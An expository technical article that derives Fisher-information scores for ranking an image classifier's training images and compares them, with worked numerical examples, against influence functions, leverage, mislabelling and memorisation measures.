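# Fisher-information scores for ranking training images by their influence on an image classifier

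## Classifiers, gradients and Fisher information

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a training set, a large collection of labelled images. Training sets contain some odd photographs and wrong labels, and people who build classifiers want to know which images most affect the finished network and which ones they should check. One family of methods uses Fisher information, a quantity from statistics. For a single image, it measures how much the network's predictions would change if the network's internal numbers changed slightly. Ranking images by this measure takes fairly little computation, and people often treat the highest-ranked images as the most influential or the most atypical. That interpretation needs checking, because the measure captures sensitivity,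 which is different from both influence and atypicality.

### From an image to a loss

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (the pixel values, for the first layer), forms weighted sums of them, adds offsets and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The list that enters the final classification layer is the feature vector, h. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the entries of h for each class, and these sums are the logits. The parameters, θ, are the weights and offsets of all the layers. Even a smaller network has around a million parameters (Martin and Elster, 2020, *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*).

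Logits can be any real numbers, so the network converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits for dog, cat and ship are 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

The cross-entropy loss for an image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The loss here is 0.35 if the label is "dog" and 3.35 if it is "ship". Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, show that this is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. A classifier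 is therefore a statistical model of labels given images, and Fisher information applies to it as to any other such model.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. If the entry for some weight is 0.2, adding 0.01 to the weight raises the loss by about 0.002. Each training step computes the gradient on a small batch of images and moves all the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

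### Fisher information, first for a coin

Take a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p, and flip it once. How fast does the log-probability of the outcome change as p changes? For heads the slope is 1/p, and for tails it is −1/(1−p). (Statisticians call this slope the "score", which is unlucky here, since everywhere else in this subject a score is the number that ranks the images.) Fisher information is the average squared slope, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

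I(p) = p · (1/p)² + (1−p) · (1/(1−p))² = 1 / (p(1−p))

One flip of a fair coin has Fisher information 4, and one flip of a coin with p = 0.9 has 11.1. The share of heads in N flips estimates p with variance p(1−p)/N. *Quantum Information Techniques for Quantum Metrology* (2022) shows for this example that the variance equals 1/(NI), where I is the information in one flip. After 100 flips, the typical error is 0.05 for the fair coin and 0.03 for the biased one. In *A Tutorial on Fisher Information*, Ly and colleagues (2017) therefore treat the fair coin as the least informative case and the one to plan for when choosing how many flips an experiment needs.

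That ordering depends on the choice of parameter, though. A softmax network's parameters affect p only through the logits. If we write the coin's probability of heads as p = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), which is softmax for two classes with logits a and 0, the slopes with respect to a are 1−p for heads and −p for tails. The information is then p(1−p), which is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.09 for the biased one, so the order is reversed. Comparing Fisher information therefore requires specifying the parameters.

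### Fisher information for a network

For a network, a label takes the place of the coin flip and the whole list θ takes the place of p. Fix an image x. For every possible label y, let g(y) be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to θ. The squared slope becomes a matrix, and the average runs over labels in proportion to the network's own predicted probabilities:

F(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) g(y) g(y)ᵀ

This is the per-image Fisher matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes for parameters i and j. Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, average the same matrix over a whole dataset and stress that the labels inside the average come from the model and in general differ from the recorded ones. The recorded label of x affects F(x) only through its effect on θ during training.

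The matrix also describes how predictions move. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is the average of log(P/Q) under P. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If a small step d changes the parameters from θ to θ + d, the predictions for x change by approximately

KL ≈ ½ dᵀ F(x) d

Martin and Elster state this approximation for a single input, and Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) state it for an average over images in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*. In both, the error shrinks with the cube of the step. There is no term proportional to d because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at d = 0, so its slope there is zero and the leading term comes from its curvature. For the coin, moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 gives an approximate divergence of ½ · 4 · 0.01² = 0.0002, which agrees with the exact value to three significant figures.

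With a million parameters, F(x) has 10¹² entries, so any ranking has to reduce it to one number, and there are several ways to do this. The expected Fisher trace is the trace of F(x), the sum of its diagonal entries. It corresponds to an average over directions. If every parameter receives independent random noise of variance s², the expected divergence is about s²/2 times the trace. Kim and colleagues instead look for the worst direction, which leads to the largest eigenvalue of the dataset-wide matrix. Martin and Elster use the direction along which the network's prediction for x gains confidence fastest. These numbers can rank images differently. The empirical Fisher trace is closely related to the expected one, but instead of averaging over labels, it takes the squared length of the loss gradient under the recorded label alone.

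### Four properties of an image

People who go looking for "interesting" training images may mean any of several things by it.

An atypical image is unlike most others of its class, whether or not its label is right. Martin and Elster made one by inverting the green colour channel of a photograph of the sea. Their network, trained on ordinary scenes, still classified the picture as "sea", although the error probability implied by its softmax output rose from 1.2% to 14.1%, which corresponds to a loss of only 0.15. This atypical image is correctly labelled, its low loss means it is not hard, and the network could not have memorised it because the altered version was not in the training data.

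A mislabelled image has the wrong recorded label, though the picture itself may be ordinary, such as a photo of a tabby cat on a sofa labelled "dog". Such errors are common in some datasets. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used two independent human relabellings of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of the images according to one relabelling and 15.7% according to the other. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of the images about whether the original label is right, so even the ground truth is somewhat uncertain.

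A wrong label often causes a high loss early in training, but the network can later learn that label, and the tabby's loss can then be near zero. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examined networks that had fitted 99–100% of their wrong labels. In these networks, looking for images where prediction and label disagree found at most 7% of the wrong labels.

A hard clean image is the reverse case, a correctly labelled image on which the model has a high loss. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong. Of the 1,833 for which relabelling gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label, and 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no model named a class actually present. Guo gives an unusual view and a partly hidden object as examples of what can make an image hard. Both would usually make the image atypical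 too, but a hard image can also be typical. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) sets apart hard clean images that lie no further from their class than the median image does. A correctly labelled, standard portrait of a husky that the network mistakes for a malamute would fit this description.

After longer training, the network classifies the husky correctly with a low loss. If a network trained without that photograph would still predict "malamute", the husky is now a memorised image, one that the network gets right only because the image was in the training set. It is no longer hard, and it was never atypical or mislabelled. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measures memorisation as the probability that the network predicts the recorded label when the image is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is not. By this measure, the tabby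 can also count as memorised once the network predicts its recorded label, "dog", and Feldman and Zhang found both atypical and mislabelled images among those with high values. But mislabelled images are not always memorised. If annotators had labelled every malamute "husky", the network would repeat the error with or without any particular photograph.

Atypicality and mislabelling depend on the picture, its class and its label. Hardness and memorisation also depend on the network, which is why the same husky picture went from hard to memorised.

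### Influence, and what it costs to measure

Leave-one-out influence is the change in a trained model when one training image is removed and the model is retrained. One can measure the change in the parameters, or in the loss or accuracy on a given image. Feldman and Zhang use the probability of classifying a test image correctly, so an influence of 0.3 means that including the training image raises that probability by 30 percentage points. When the probability is measured on the removed image itself, the influence equals their memorisation value.

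Applying this definition directly takes an enormous number of training runs. Training involves chance (in the starting parameters, for example), so two networks differ somewhat even when they are trained on identical data, and a single retraining cannot separate the effect of the missing image from random variation. Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating one image's influence with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs. For σ = 0.1 and 50,000 images, that is about five million runs. They instead trained a few thousand networks on random subsets of the images and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it, which still takes far more computation than most people have available.

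A Fisher score is appealing because it needs only gradients from one existing network. However, F(x) measures how much the predictions for x change when the model changes, while influence measures how much the model changes when x is removed from the training set. The definition of F(x) doesn't involve removing an image or retraining, so a link between the two needs to be supported by an argument or an experiment.

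### Scoring a ranking

For a yes-or-no property such as mislabelling, the usual summary of a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random image with the property scores higher than a random image without it, with ties counting half. Suppose two mislabelled images score 9 and 4, and three correctly labelled ones score 7, 3 and 1. The mislabelled image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to rank images with the property below the others.

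When targets are rare, a ranking with a high AUROC can still have mostly false alarms at the top. For example, if 100 of 10,000 images are mislabelled, a cut-off might catch 80 of them along with 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93, yet only about 7.5% of the images above the cut-off are mislabelled. Anyone who plans to inspect or delete the top of a ranking should check this percentage as well as the AUROC.

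We can now ask whether a high Fisher score means that an image has high influence on the trained model, and whether it means that the image is atypical or mislabelled.

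## Deriving the score for a softmax classifier

The meaning of a high Fisher score depends partly on the version of the score. All the versions in use start from the same gradient, which has a very simple form for a softmax classifier.

### From the loss to the matrix

For an image with recorded label y, the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits is

loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the logit z_k rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p_k. The first term falls at rate 1 if k is the recorded class and otherwise stays the same. So the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is

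p − e_y

where e_y is a list with 1 in position y and 0 everywhere else. The network that gave dog, cat and ship the probabilities (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) has the gradient (−0.295, 0.259, 0.035) if the label is "dog" and (0.705, 0.259, −0.965) if it is "ship". The entries sum to zero apart from rounding, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Fisher information needs the average of the outer product of this gradient with itself, over labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. Multiplying out gives

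(p − e_y)(p − e_y)ᵀ = p pᵀ − p e_yᵀ − e_y pᵀ + e_y e_yᵀ

The average of e_y is p, and the average of e_y e_yᵀ is diag(p), the matrix with p along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The four terms therefore average to p pᵀ − p pᵀ − p pᵀ + diag(p), which leaves

diag(p) − p pᵀ

With two classes, both diagonal entries equal p(1−p), the information that one coin flip carries about its logit.

The last step goes from logits to parameters. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, a table with one row per class and one column per parameter, in which row k is the gradient of z_k. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ(p − e_y), and so

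F(x) = Jᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) J

*BackSplit* (Saluja, Cihangir et al., 2025) proves the same formula for networks that classify the individual pixels of medical scans. The middle factor depends only on the predicted probabilities, and J depends only on how the logits change with the parameters.

The middle factor is also the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, whatever the label, which links F(x) to the curvature of the loss. In *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, Faller and Martin (2026) use the average of F(x) over the dataset, called the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, in place of the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The Hessian for one image has an extra term that depends on the recorded label: the second derivatives of each logit multiplied by the entries of p − e_y. This term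 averages to zero over labels drawn from the model, since p − e_y does. *RelatIF* (2020) uses this step to derive the equality of the Fisher matrix and the averaged Hessian, and stresses that it works only for an average over the model's own distribution. F(x) is therefore the part of the loss curvature for x that does not depend on the label, and it can differ a lot from the full curvature when the network disagrees with the label.

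F(x) also has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, where K is the number of classes, because the middle factor gives zero when it multiplies a vector of equal numbers. In a ten-class network with a million parameters, this means that, to leading order, at most nine independent directions of parameter change affect the prediction for any one image.

### Three ways to get one number

Take the expected Fisher trace first. Written with the rows j_k of the Jacobian and their average j̄ = Σ_k p_k j_k, it is

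tr F(x) = Σ_y p_y |g(y)|² = Σ_k p_k |j_k − j̄|²

The score is the probability-weighted variance of the logit gradients across classes. It is large when several classes have appreciable probability and their logit gradients differ. It goes to zero as one class's probability approaches 1, provided the logit gradients stay bounded.

The trace accounts for every label and direction, but not for how sensitivity is distributed across directions. An image whose matrix has nonzero eigenvalues 5 and 5 gets the same trace as one with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10, although the second prediction is twice as sensitive in its most sensitive direction. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, distinguishes them (7.1 against 10). *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures, together with a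 Fisher entropy, to decide when a detector of AI-generated images should reject its own prediction. Liu and Gurevych defend the trace by citing earlier work in which it correlated well with the full matrix as a signal of how training was progressing. However, that evidence concerns averages over a dataset, which isn't enough to justify using the trace to rank individual images.

A more awkward problem is that the trace can change even when the network's predictions do not. Suppose a network has two layers of weights, no offsets, and a ReLU function between the layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling all the weights in the first layer and halving those in the second leaves the predictions for every image unchanged. But the slopes for the first layer halve and those for the second double, so the first layer's share of the trace shrinks by a factor of 4 and the second layer's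 grows by a factor of 4. If image A has shares of 8 and 1, and image B has shares of 2 and 4, A ranks first, by 9 to 6. After the rescaling, A has 2 + 4 = 6 and B has 0.5 + 16 = 16.5, so B ranks first. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, raise the same objection to plain gradient norms, and point out that there is no uniform rule for making the weights of a convolution layer comparable with the scale parameters of a normalisation layer.

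The trace is still a definite number for a given trained network. The starting values, the optimiser and any penalty on large weights all affect the scaling, so training does not pick it arbitrarily. Comparing traces between two differently built networks is much harder to justify than comparing the traces of two images in one network.

The empirical Fisher trace, |Jᵀ(p − e_y)|², is the recorded label's term in the average that defines the expected trace, without its weight p_y. *Radial-Angular Geometry for Reliable Update Diagnosis in Noisy-Label Learning* (Peng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to look for wrong labels, and says that the name is a convention for a single gradient and that the number is not treated as an estimate of the true Fisher information. *RelatIF* allows recorded labels to stand in for model labels when the network's probabilities are close to the true ones, but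 that argument concerns an average over a whole training set, and a single image has only one recorded label. Unlike the expected trace, the empirical trace reflects whether the network agrees with the recorded label, but it omits the contribution of every other label. Both traces depend on the parameterisation.

The remaining option is to fix one direction v in parameter space and compute vᵀF(x)v, which Martin and Elster call the Fisher form. Their direction is the negative gradient of the prediction entropy:

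v = −∇_θ H(x), where H(x) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Martin and Elster reason that a small step towards more confidence should change the predictions a great deal when the input is unlike any of the training data. If a = Jv denotes the rates at which the logits change along v, the quadratic form equals aᵀ(diag(p) − p pᵀ)a, the variance of the entries of a under the probabilities p. The form ignores sensitivity in all directions other than v. Because v is a gradient and is not normalised, the form also depends on the parameterisation and gives steep gradients more weight than the trace does.

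This choice of v has an odd consequence. Differentiating the entropy with respect to a logit gives

−∂H/∂z_k = p_k (log p_k + H)

If all classes have equal probability, log p_k equals −H and all of these derivatives are zero, so v and the Fisher form are zero too. An image about which the network is maximally uncertain therefore gets the lowest possible score, although its expected trace may be very large. An earlier version, from Martin and Elster's *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019), does not have this feature. It takes v to be the gradient of log p for the predicted class, multiplied by the learning rate. Half the form then approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence caused by one training step on that image under its predicted label, which is easier to interpret. Martin and Elster also tried dividing v by its length to remove the effect of the gradient's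 size.

### The last-layer forms

If only the weights W of the final layer count as parameters, and there are no offsets, the logits are z = Wh and the gradient of the loss with respect to W is the outer product (p − e_y)hᵀ. Its squared length is the product of two squared lengths:

empirical last-layer score = |p − e_y|² |h|²

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this structure to compare gradients between ImageNet images with less computation. The dot product of two such gradients equals the dot product of their residuals p − e_y times the dot product of their feature vectors, so it can be computed without constructing the full gradients.

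The expected version follows by averaging over labels drawn from p. Since |p − e_y|² = |p|² − 2p_y + 1, and the average of p_y under p is |p|² = Σ_c p_c², the average of the whole expression is 1 − Σ_c p_c². Hence

expected last-layer score = (1 − Σ_c p_c²) |h|²

The first factor is the chance that two labels drawn independently from p differ. It cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, while the corresponding factor in the empirical score can come close to 2. If the layer has offsets, |h|² becomes |h|² + 1 in both formulas.

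The length of the feature vector can therefore matter as much as the prediction. An image whose features are three times as long gets nine times the score at the same probabilities. The scores also depend on how the network is parameterised. Doubling every feature and halving the final weights multiplies all last-layer scores by 4, which preserves the ranking, but doubling a single feature and halving the weights that multiply it can reorder the images.

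How well does the last layer stand in for the whole network? Peng and colleagues give an exact answer for the empirical trace. The full trace equals the last-layer score plus ε, the squared length of the gradient for all the earlier layers. As ε cannot be negative, the last-layer score is a lower bound. If ε is at most κ times the last-layer score, then

last-layer score ≤ full trace ≤ (1 + κ) · last-layer score

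Image i is then certain to outrank image j on the full trace if its last-layer score exceeds (1 + κ_j) times that of j. Suppose the last-layer scores of i and j are 6 and 4. If the earlier layers add at most 40% to j's score, its full trace is at most 5.6, so i ranks higher. If they may add up to 200%, j's full trace could be as high as 12, so either image could rank higher.

However, κ is unknown, and measuring it requires the gradient for the earlier layers, which the shortcut avoids computing. In practice, one would check κ on a sample of images. κ also need not shrink as the network fits an image better. The gradient for the earlier layers is a linear function of p − e_y, so if the residual halves without changing direction, both ε and the last-layer score fall by a factor of 4 and their ratio does not change. Peng and colleagues accept that their conditions guarantee nothing about the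 full network in general.

### Four images

The table applies the last-layer formulas to four images in a three-class problem, all with |h|² = 10.

| Image | Probabilities | Recorded label | Expected | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, confident prediction | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1 | 0.394 | 0.006 |
| Wrong label, not fitted | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 2 | 0.394 | 19.4 |
| Correct label, near-tie | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 1 | 5.10 | 4.90 |
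| Wrong label, fitted | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 2 | 0.394 | 0.006 |

For the first image, Σ_c p_c² is 0.9606, so the expected score is (1 − 0.9606) · 10 = 0.394. Under label 1, the residual is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) and its squared length is 0.0006, so the empirical score is 0.0006 · 10 = 0.006. Under label 2, the residual is (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) and the empirical score is 19.4.

The expected score is the same for the first two images because they have the same probabilities and features. No method of computing the expected trace can separate a clean image from a mislabelled one if all the quantities that depend on the picture are the same. The expected score ranks the near-tie, whose label is correct but barely preferred, well above the other three images. The empirical score is highest, by a wide margin, for the image whose wrong label the network has not fitted. Once the network has learned the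 wrong label, both scores are identical to those of the clean image, and only a difference in the features, or in J for the earlier layers, could separate the two.

The expected score is the average of the empirical scores for each possible label, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. For the first image this is 0.98 · 0.006 + 0.01 · 19.4 + 0.01 · 19.4 = 0.394. About 98.5% of that total comes from the two labels with a predicted probability of only 0.01. The expected score for a confidently classified image therefore mostly reflects labels that the image almost certainly doesn't have.

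The value of the Fisher form depends on the chosen direction. With only the final weights as parameters, it equals |h|⁴ times the variance, under p, of the entropy derivatives p_k(log p_k + H). This gives 0.036 for the confident clean image and 0.006 for the near-tie, the reverse of the expected trace's order. With the 2019 direction and a learning rate of 1, the values are 0.0018 and 24.3, so the near-tie again scores far higher. Dividing that direction by its length changes them to 0.29 and 4.95, quite close to the two expected scores. Two published definitions by the same authors can therefore rank the same two predictions in opposite orders. The whole network could order these images differently, since the earlier layers also contribute.

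### Computing the scores

The exact expected trace for the whole network takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network to get the probabilities p.
2. For each class k, backpropagate log p_k (that is, apply the chain rule backwards through the layers) to get the gradient g(k), and compute its squared length.
3. Multiply each squared length by p_k and add the results.
4. Repeat for all images and sort.

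The gradients have to be computed separately for each image. Training software normally adds up the gradients in a batch, but the squared length of a sum differs from the sum of squared lengths. For example, if two images have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, the gradients add up to 0, although each contributes 1 to its own image's trace. One can either process the images one at a time, which is slow, or store a gradient for every image in the batch, which takes a lot of memory. Normalisation layers should use their fixed, stored statistics during this computation, because otherwise an image's gradient depends on the other images in the batch.

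With K classes, the exact trace takes K backward passes per image, so scoring the training set takes as many as K rounds of training. For ten classes this is affordable. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it costs far more than training the network did. The matrix itself never has to exist, however. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, write F(x) as LLᵀ, where L has one row per parameter and only K columns, and get each column by backpropagating one weighted sum of logits. The trace is the sum of the squared entries of L. (Anyone who implements this should transpose the softmax factor given in their appendix, or the product comes out wrong.)

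For large K, Sharma and colleagues suggest drawing labels at random from p, though they used the exact sum in their own experiments. The empirical trace under a label drawn from the model is correct on average, but the table shows that a few draws can give a poor estimate. For the confident clean image, 98% of draws give 0.006 and 2% give 19.4. The standard deviation of one draw is 2.7, about seven times the exact trace, and reducing the typical error to 10% takes around 4,750 draws. For an image classified this confidently, the exact sum would take less computation even with 1,000 classes.

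Random signs work much better than random labels here. This method draws a random sign r_k = ±1 for every class, forms the weights w_k = √p_k r_k − p_k Σ_j √p_j r_j, and backpropagates Σ_k w_k z_k while holding the weights constant. It applies Hutchinson's estimator, a standard method, so the squared length of the gradient also equals the expected trace on average. For the same image and the final layer alone, one draw has a standard deviation of 0.21, and about 27 draws reduce the error to 10%.

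Martin and Elster (2019) proposed a different way to reduce computation, merging all classes except the predicted one into a single class "other". One backward pass then suffices, because the gradients of log p and log(1−p) lie along the same line. But merging discards information. Saluja and colleagues give the exact loss as the Fisher matrix of the other classes among themselves, multiplied by their total probability. The loss is small if one of those classes has most of that probability. For the near-tie in the table, the last-layer trace falls only from 5.10 to 4.90, but for probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) it falls from 6.6 to 3.6. Merging therefore moves the second of these images from first to last in the ranking.

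The empirical trace takes one backward pass per image, regardless of the number of classes. The Fisher form also takes little compute because it needs only the rates at which the probabilities change along v. One backward pass gives v. Martin and Elster then approximate the rates by shifting the parameters a tiny distance along v and running the image through the network again. They used a step of 0.0001 in their test on handwritten digits. The approximation avoids a second backward pass, but each image has its own v and so needs its own shifted network.

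All of this takes far more computation than the last-layer scores, which need only p and h from a forward pass and run easily in batches. Peng and colleagues timed training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An existing method for noisy labels took 98 seconds per pass through the data, and theirs took 110. The extra 12 seconds cover the last-layer trace, a comparison of gradient directions and a second, slowly averaged copy of the network, so the trace alone adds very little time.

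### Published measures called "influence"

The idea that a Fisher score measures influence comes partly from loose wording. Yumlembam and colleagues correctly describe Fisher information as the sensitivity of the predictions to small changes in the parameters, but elsewhere in the same paper they say it captures "the sensitivity of model parameters to input variations". That would make it a measure of how the trained parameters respond to data, and so of influence.

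Shu and Zhu do define an "influence measure" for each training image, and abbreviate it FI, which is easy to misread as Fisher information. It is

FI = ∇f G† ∇fᵀ

where f is usually the loss under the recorded label, ∇f is its gradient with respect to whatever one perturbs (the pixels or the parameters), G is the Fisher matrix for the same perturbation, and G† is its pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for matrices with zero eigenvalues. FI is the largest squared change in the loss, per unit of squared change in the predictions, that any small perturbation can produce. The Fisher matrix thus enters through its inverse, where the trace would use it directly. No image leaves the training set and nobody retrains the network, so "influence" here means local sensitivity.

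Shu and Zhu prove that FI does not change under any smooth, invertible rewriting of the perturbed quantities, which removes the scaling problem that affects the trace. For the parameters of a softmax network, the price of this is high. Substituting ∇f = (p − e_y)ᵀJ and G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − p pᵀ)J, and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to find the maximum, gives

FI = (1 − p_y) / p_y = exp(loss) − 1

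as long as the parameters can move all the logits independently. They can whenever the final layer's weights are among them and h is not zero. J has dropped out completely. The four images in the table get 0.02, 99, 1 and 0.02, and the ranking is identical to ranking by loss. The same cancellation occurs for pixels if they can move the logits independently, which would explain why Shu and Zhu found very similar patterns for the two kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10.

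A later measure in the same family does take training into account. In *Enhancing Prediction Performance Through Influence Measure*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) perturb the pixels of one training image and account for how the fitted parameters change. In their formula, ∇f becomes the gradient of the average loss on a separate validation set with respect to those pixels, and G becomes the Fisher matrix of the image's own prediction with respect to the same pixels, including the effect of the refitted parameters. They approximate the refitting with second derivatives instead of retraining. Their data-trimming procedure removes the images with the highest values.

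This measure is closer to what most people mean by influence, since it concerns a training image's effect on other images. It still measures the effect of altering the image slightly and squares the result, so an image can score equally high whether altering it would help or harm performance on the validation set. The exact version also requires a lot of computation, including a term that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Yu and colleagues therefore approximate the matrices, compute the measure for a subset of the images, such as 20%, and train a random forest, a standard prediction method, to estimate the ranks of the rest.

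Other methods consider the effect of removing a training image. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) approximates the distribution of plausible parameters with a Gaussian and estimates one image's contribution from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Gaussians with and without that image. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) weights gradients by an inverse Fisher matrix.

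## When the score measures influence on the trained model

Methods that estimate the effect of removing a training image usually weight gradients by an inverse matrix, but the plain Fisher trace does not. Deriving the trace from influence takes a series of approximations, most of which are sound for simple models but doubtful for deep networks.

### From a gradient to a removed image

The chain starts with influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that estimates the effect of removing a data point without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to image classifiers. Let g_i be the loss gradient for training image i under its recorded label, n the number of training images and H the Hessian of the average loss. At an optimum, the average gradient is zero. Taking out image i leaves a gradient of −g_i/n, so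 the parameters have to move until the gradient is zero again. One Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature, gives

θ₋ᵢ − θ ≈ H⁻¹g_i / n

The loss on any image j then changes by about g_jᵀH⁻¹g_i / n. For j = i, this is the self-influence:

self-influence = g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i / n

An image's influence on its own loss is never negative when H is positive definite, so removing the image raises that loss or leaves it unchanged. Removing it can raise or lower the loss on other images. Calling an image influential can therefore mean that it moves the parameters, changes its own prediction or changes predictions on other images, and each of these effects has its own formula.

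Koh and Liang interpret H⁻¹ as the "resistance" of the other training images. If moving the parameters in the direction of g_i has little effect on the other images' loss, image i has a large effect on the parameters. In a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out H⁻¹ made every training image of the test image's class look helpful and every image of the other class look harmful, although many images of the same class were in fact harmful.

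### Using the Fisher matrix as the Hessian

For softmax cross-entropy, the Hessian is H = F + R, where F is the average of the per-image Fisher matrices and R is the average of the label-dependent terms, which are residuals times second derivatives of the logits. R is zero if the logits are linear in the parameters, as they are when only the final layer's parameters are considered and its input features are fixed. Otherwise, R is small only if the residuals are small or cancel across images.

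*Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix* (Lev and Wilson, 2026) analyses the accuracy of influence estimates that use F and compares them with estimates that use H. An earlier version, *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, argues that the two should agree because R often shrinks as training accuracy improves. This argument is only partly reassuring, because the residual and the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ inside F both shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − p_y as p_y approaches 1. R can therefore become tiny without becoming small compared with F.

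The error bound in the earlier version has a similar limitation. It assumes strong convexity, which deep networks lack. Two of its terms shrink as 1/n², but the term for replacing H by F shrinks only as 1/n, multiplied by a measure of the residuals, the differences between the predictions and the recorded labels. Removing one image also moves the parameters by an amount of order 1/n. The bound therefore allows an error as large as the effect being estimated, however large the dataset, unless the residuals vanish or the logits are linear in the parameters.

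In practice, F has two clear advantages over H. Multiplying a vector by F takes about three evaluations of the network instead of four, and F has no negative eigenvalues. Lev and Wilson estimated the cross-validation loss of a very wide two-layer network that predicts income from census data, leaving out about 20% of the data at a time. The Fisher version took about half as long as the Hessian version and followed the trend of the test loss, while the Hessian version was unstable and gave invalid estimates. They also scored aeroplane and car photographs from CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network. The most influential images were the same under both versions, and no image's two scores differed by as much as 20% of the largest score. A difference of that size could still reorder the middle of the ranking, and the test compared the two estimates only with each other, not with the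 results of retraining.

In *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) compared the matrices against refitting. They trained a small network on 2,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and predicted how its outputs would shift if a training label changed slightly. The predictions had an R² of 0.92 with the exact Hessian (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average shift) and 0.74 with the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals F for softmax. So replacing the Hessian lost some accuracy even in a small network trained until it converged.

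### Leverage and the plain trace

Self-influence still depends on the recorded label. To get to the expected trace, one has to average over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Since gᵀF⁻¹g = tr(F⁻¹ggᵀ), and the average of ggᵀ is the per-image Fisher matrix F_i, the averaged self-influence is

tr(F⁻¹F_i) / n

For linear regression with unit noise, the score is x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i, which statisticians call the leverage of data point i. Leverage is how far a fitted value moves when its own measured value moves by one unit. It depends on how unusual x_i is, not on the measured value. The leverages sum to the number of parameters, as do the network scores if F is invertible.

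The plain trace gives the same ranking only if F is a multiple of the identity, that is, if the training set constrains every direction in parameter space equally. Suppose, for example, that a final layer has two features, h₁ and h₂, and two classes, with a logit of θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ for class 1 and zero for class 0. Ninety training images have features (3, 0) and ten have (0, 1). In both groups, 70% of the labels are class 1, so the fitted probability of class 1 is 0.7 for every image. The average Fisher matrix is then diagonal, with entries 1.701 and 0.021.

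| | One of the 90 images | One of the 10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Fisher trace | 1.89 | 0.21 |
| Leverage, tr(F⁻¹F_i)/n | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| Self-influence if the label is class 1 | 0.0048 | 0.043 |
| Actual rise in own loss after refitting | 0.0048 | 0.049 |
| Self-influence if the label is class 0 | 0.026 | 0.233 |
| Actual rise in own loss after refitting | 0.027 | 0.300 |

The trace gives an image from the large group a score nine times higher than one from the small group, while the leverage gives it a score nine times lower. Refitting confirms the leverage ranking. Images in the large group have longer features, which raise their trace, but each shares its parameter with 89 others, so removing one changes the parameter little. The estimates are also good here, and the largest error is for an image with both high leverage and an unlikely label. For linear regression, the exact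 deletion formula divides by one minus the leverage. Doing the same here improves the worst estimate from 0.233 to 0.259.

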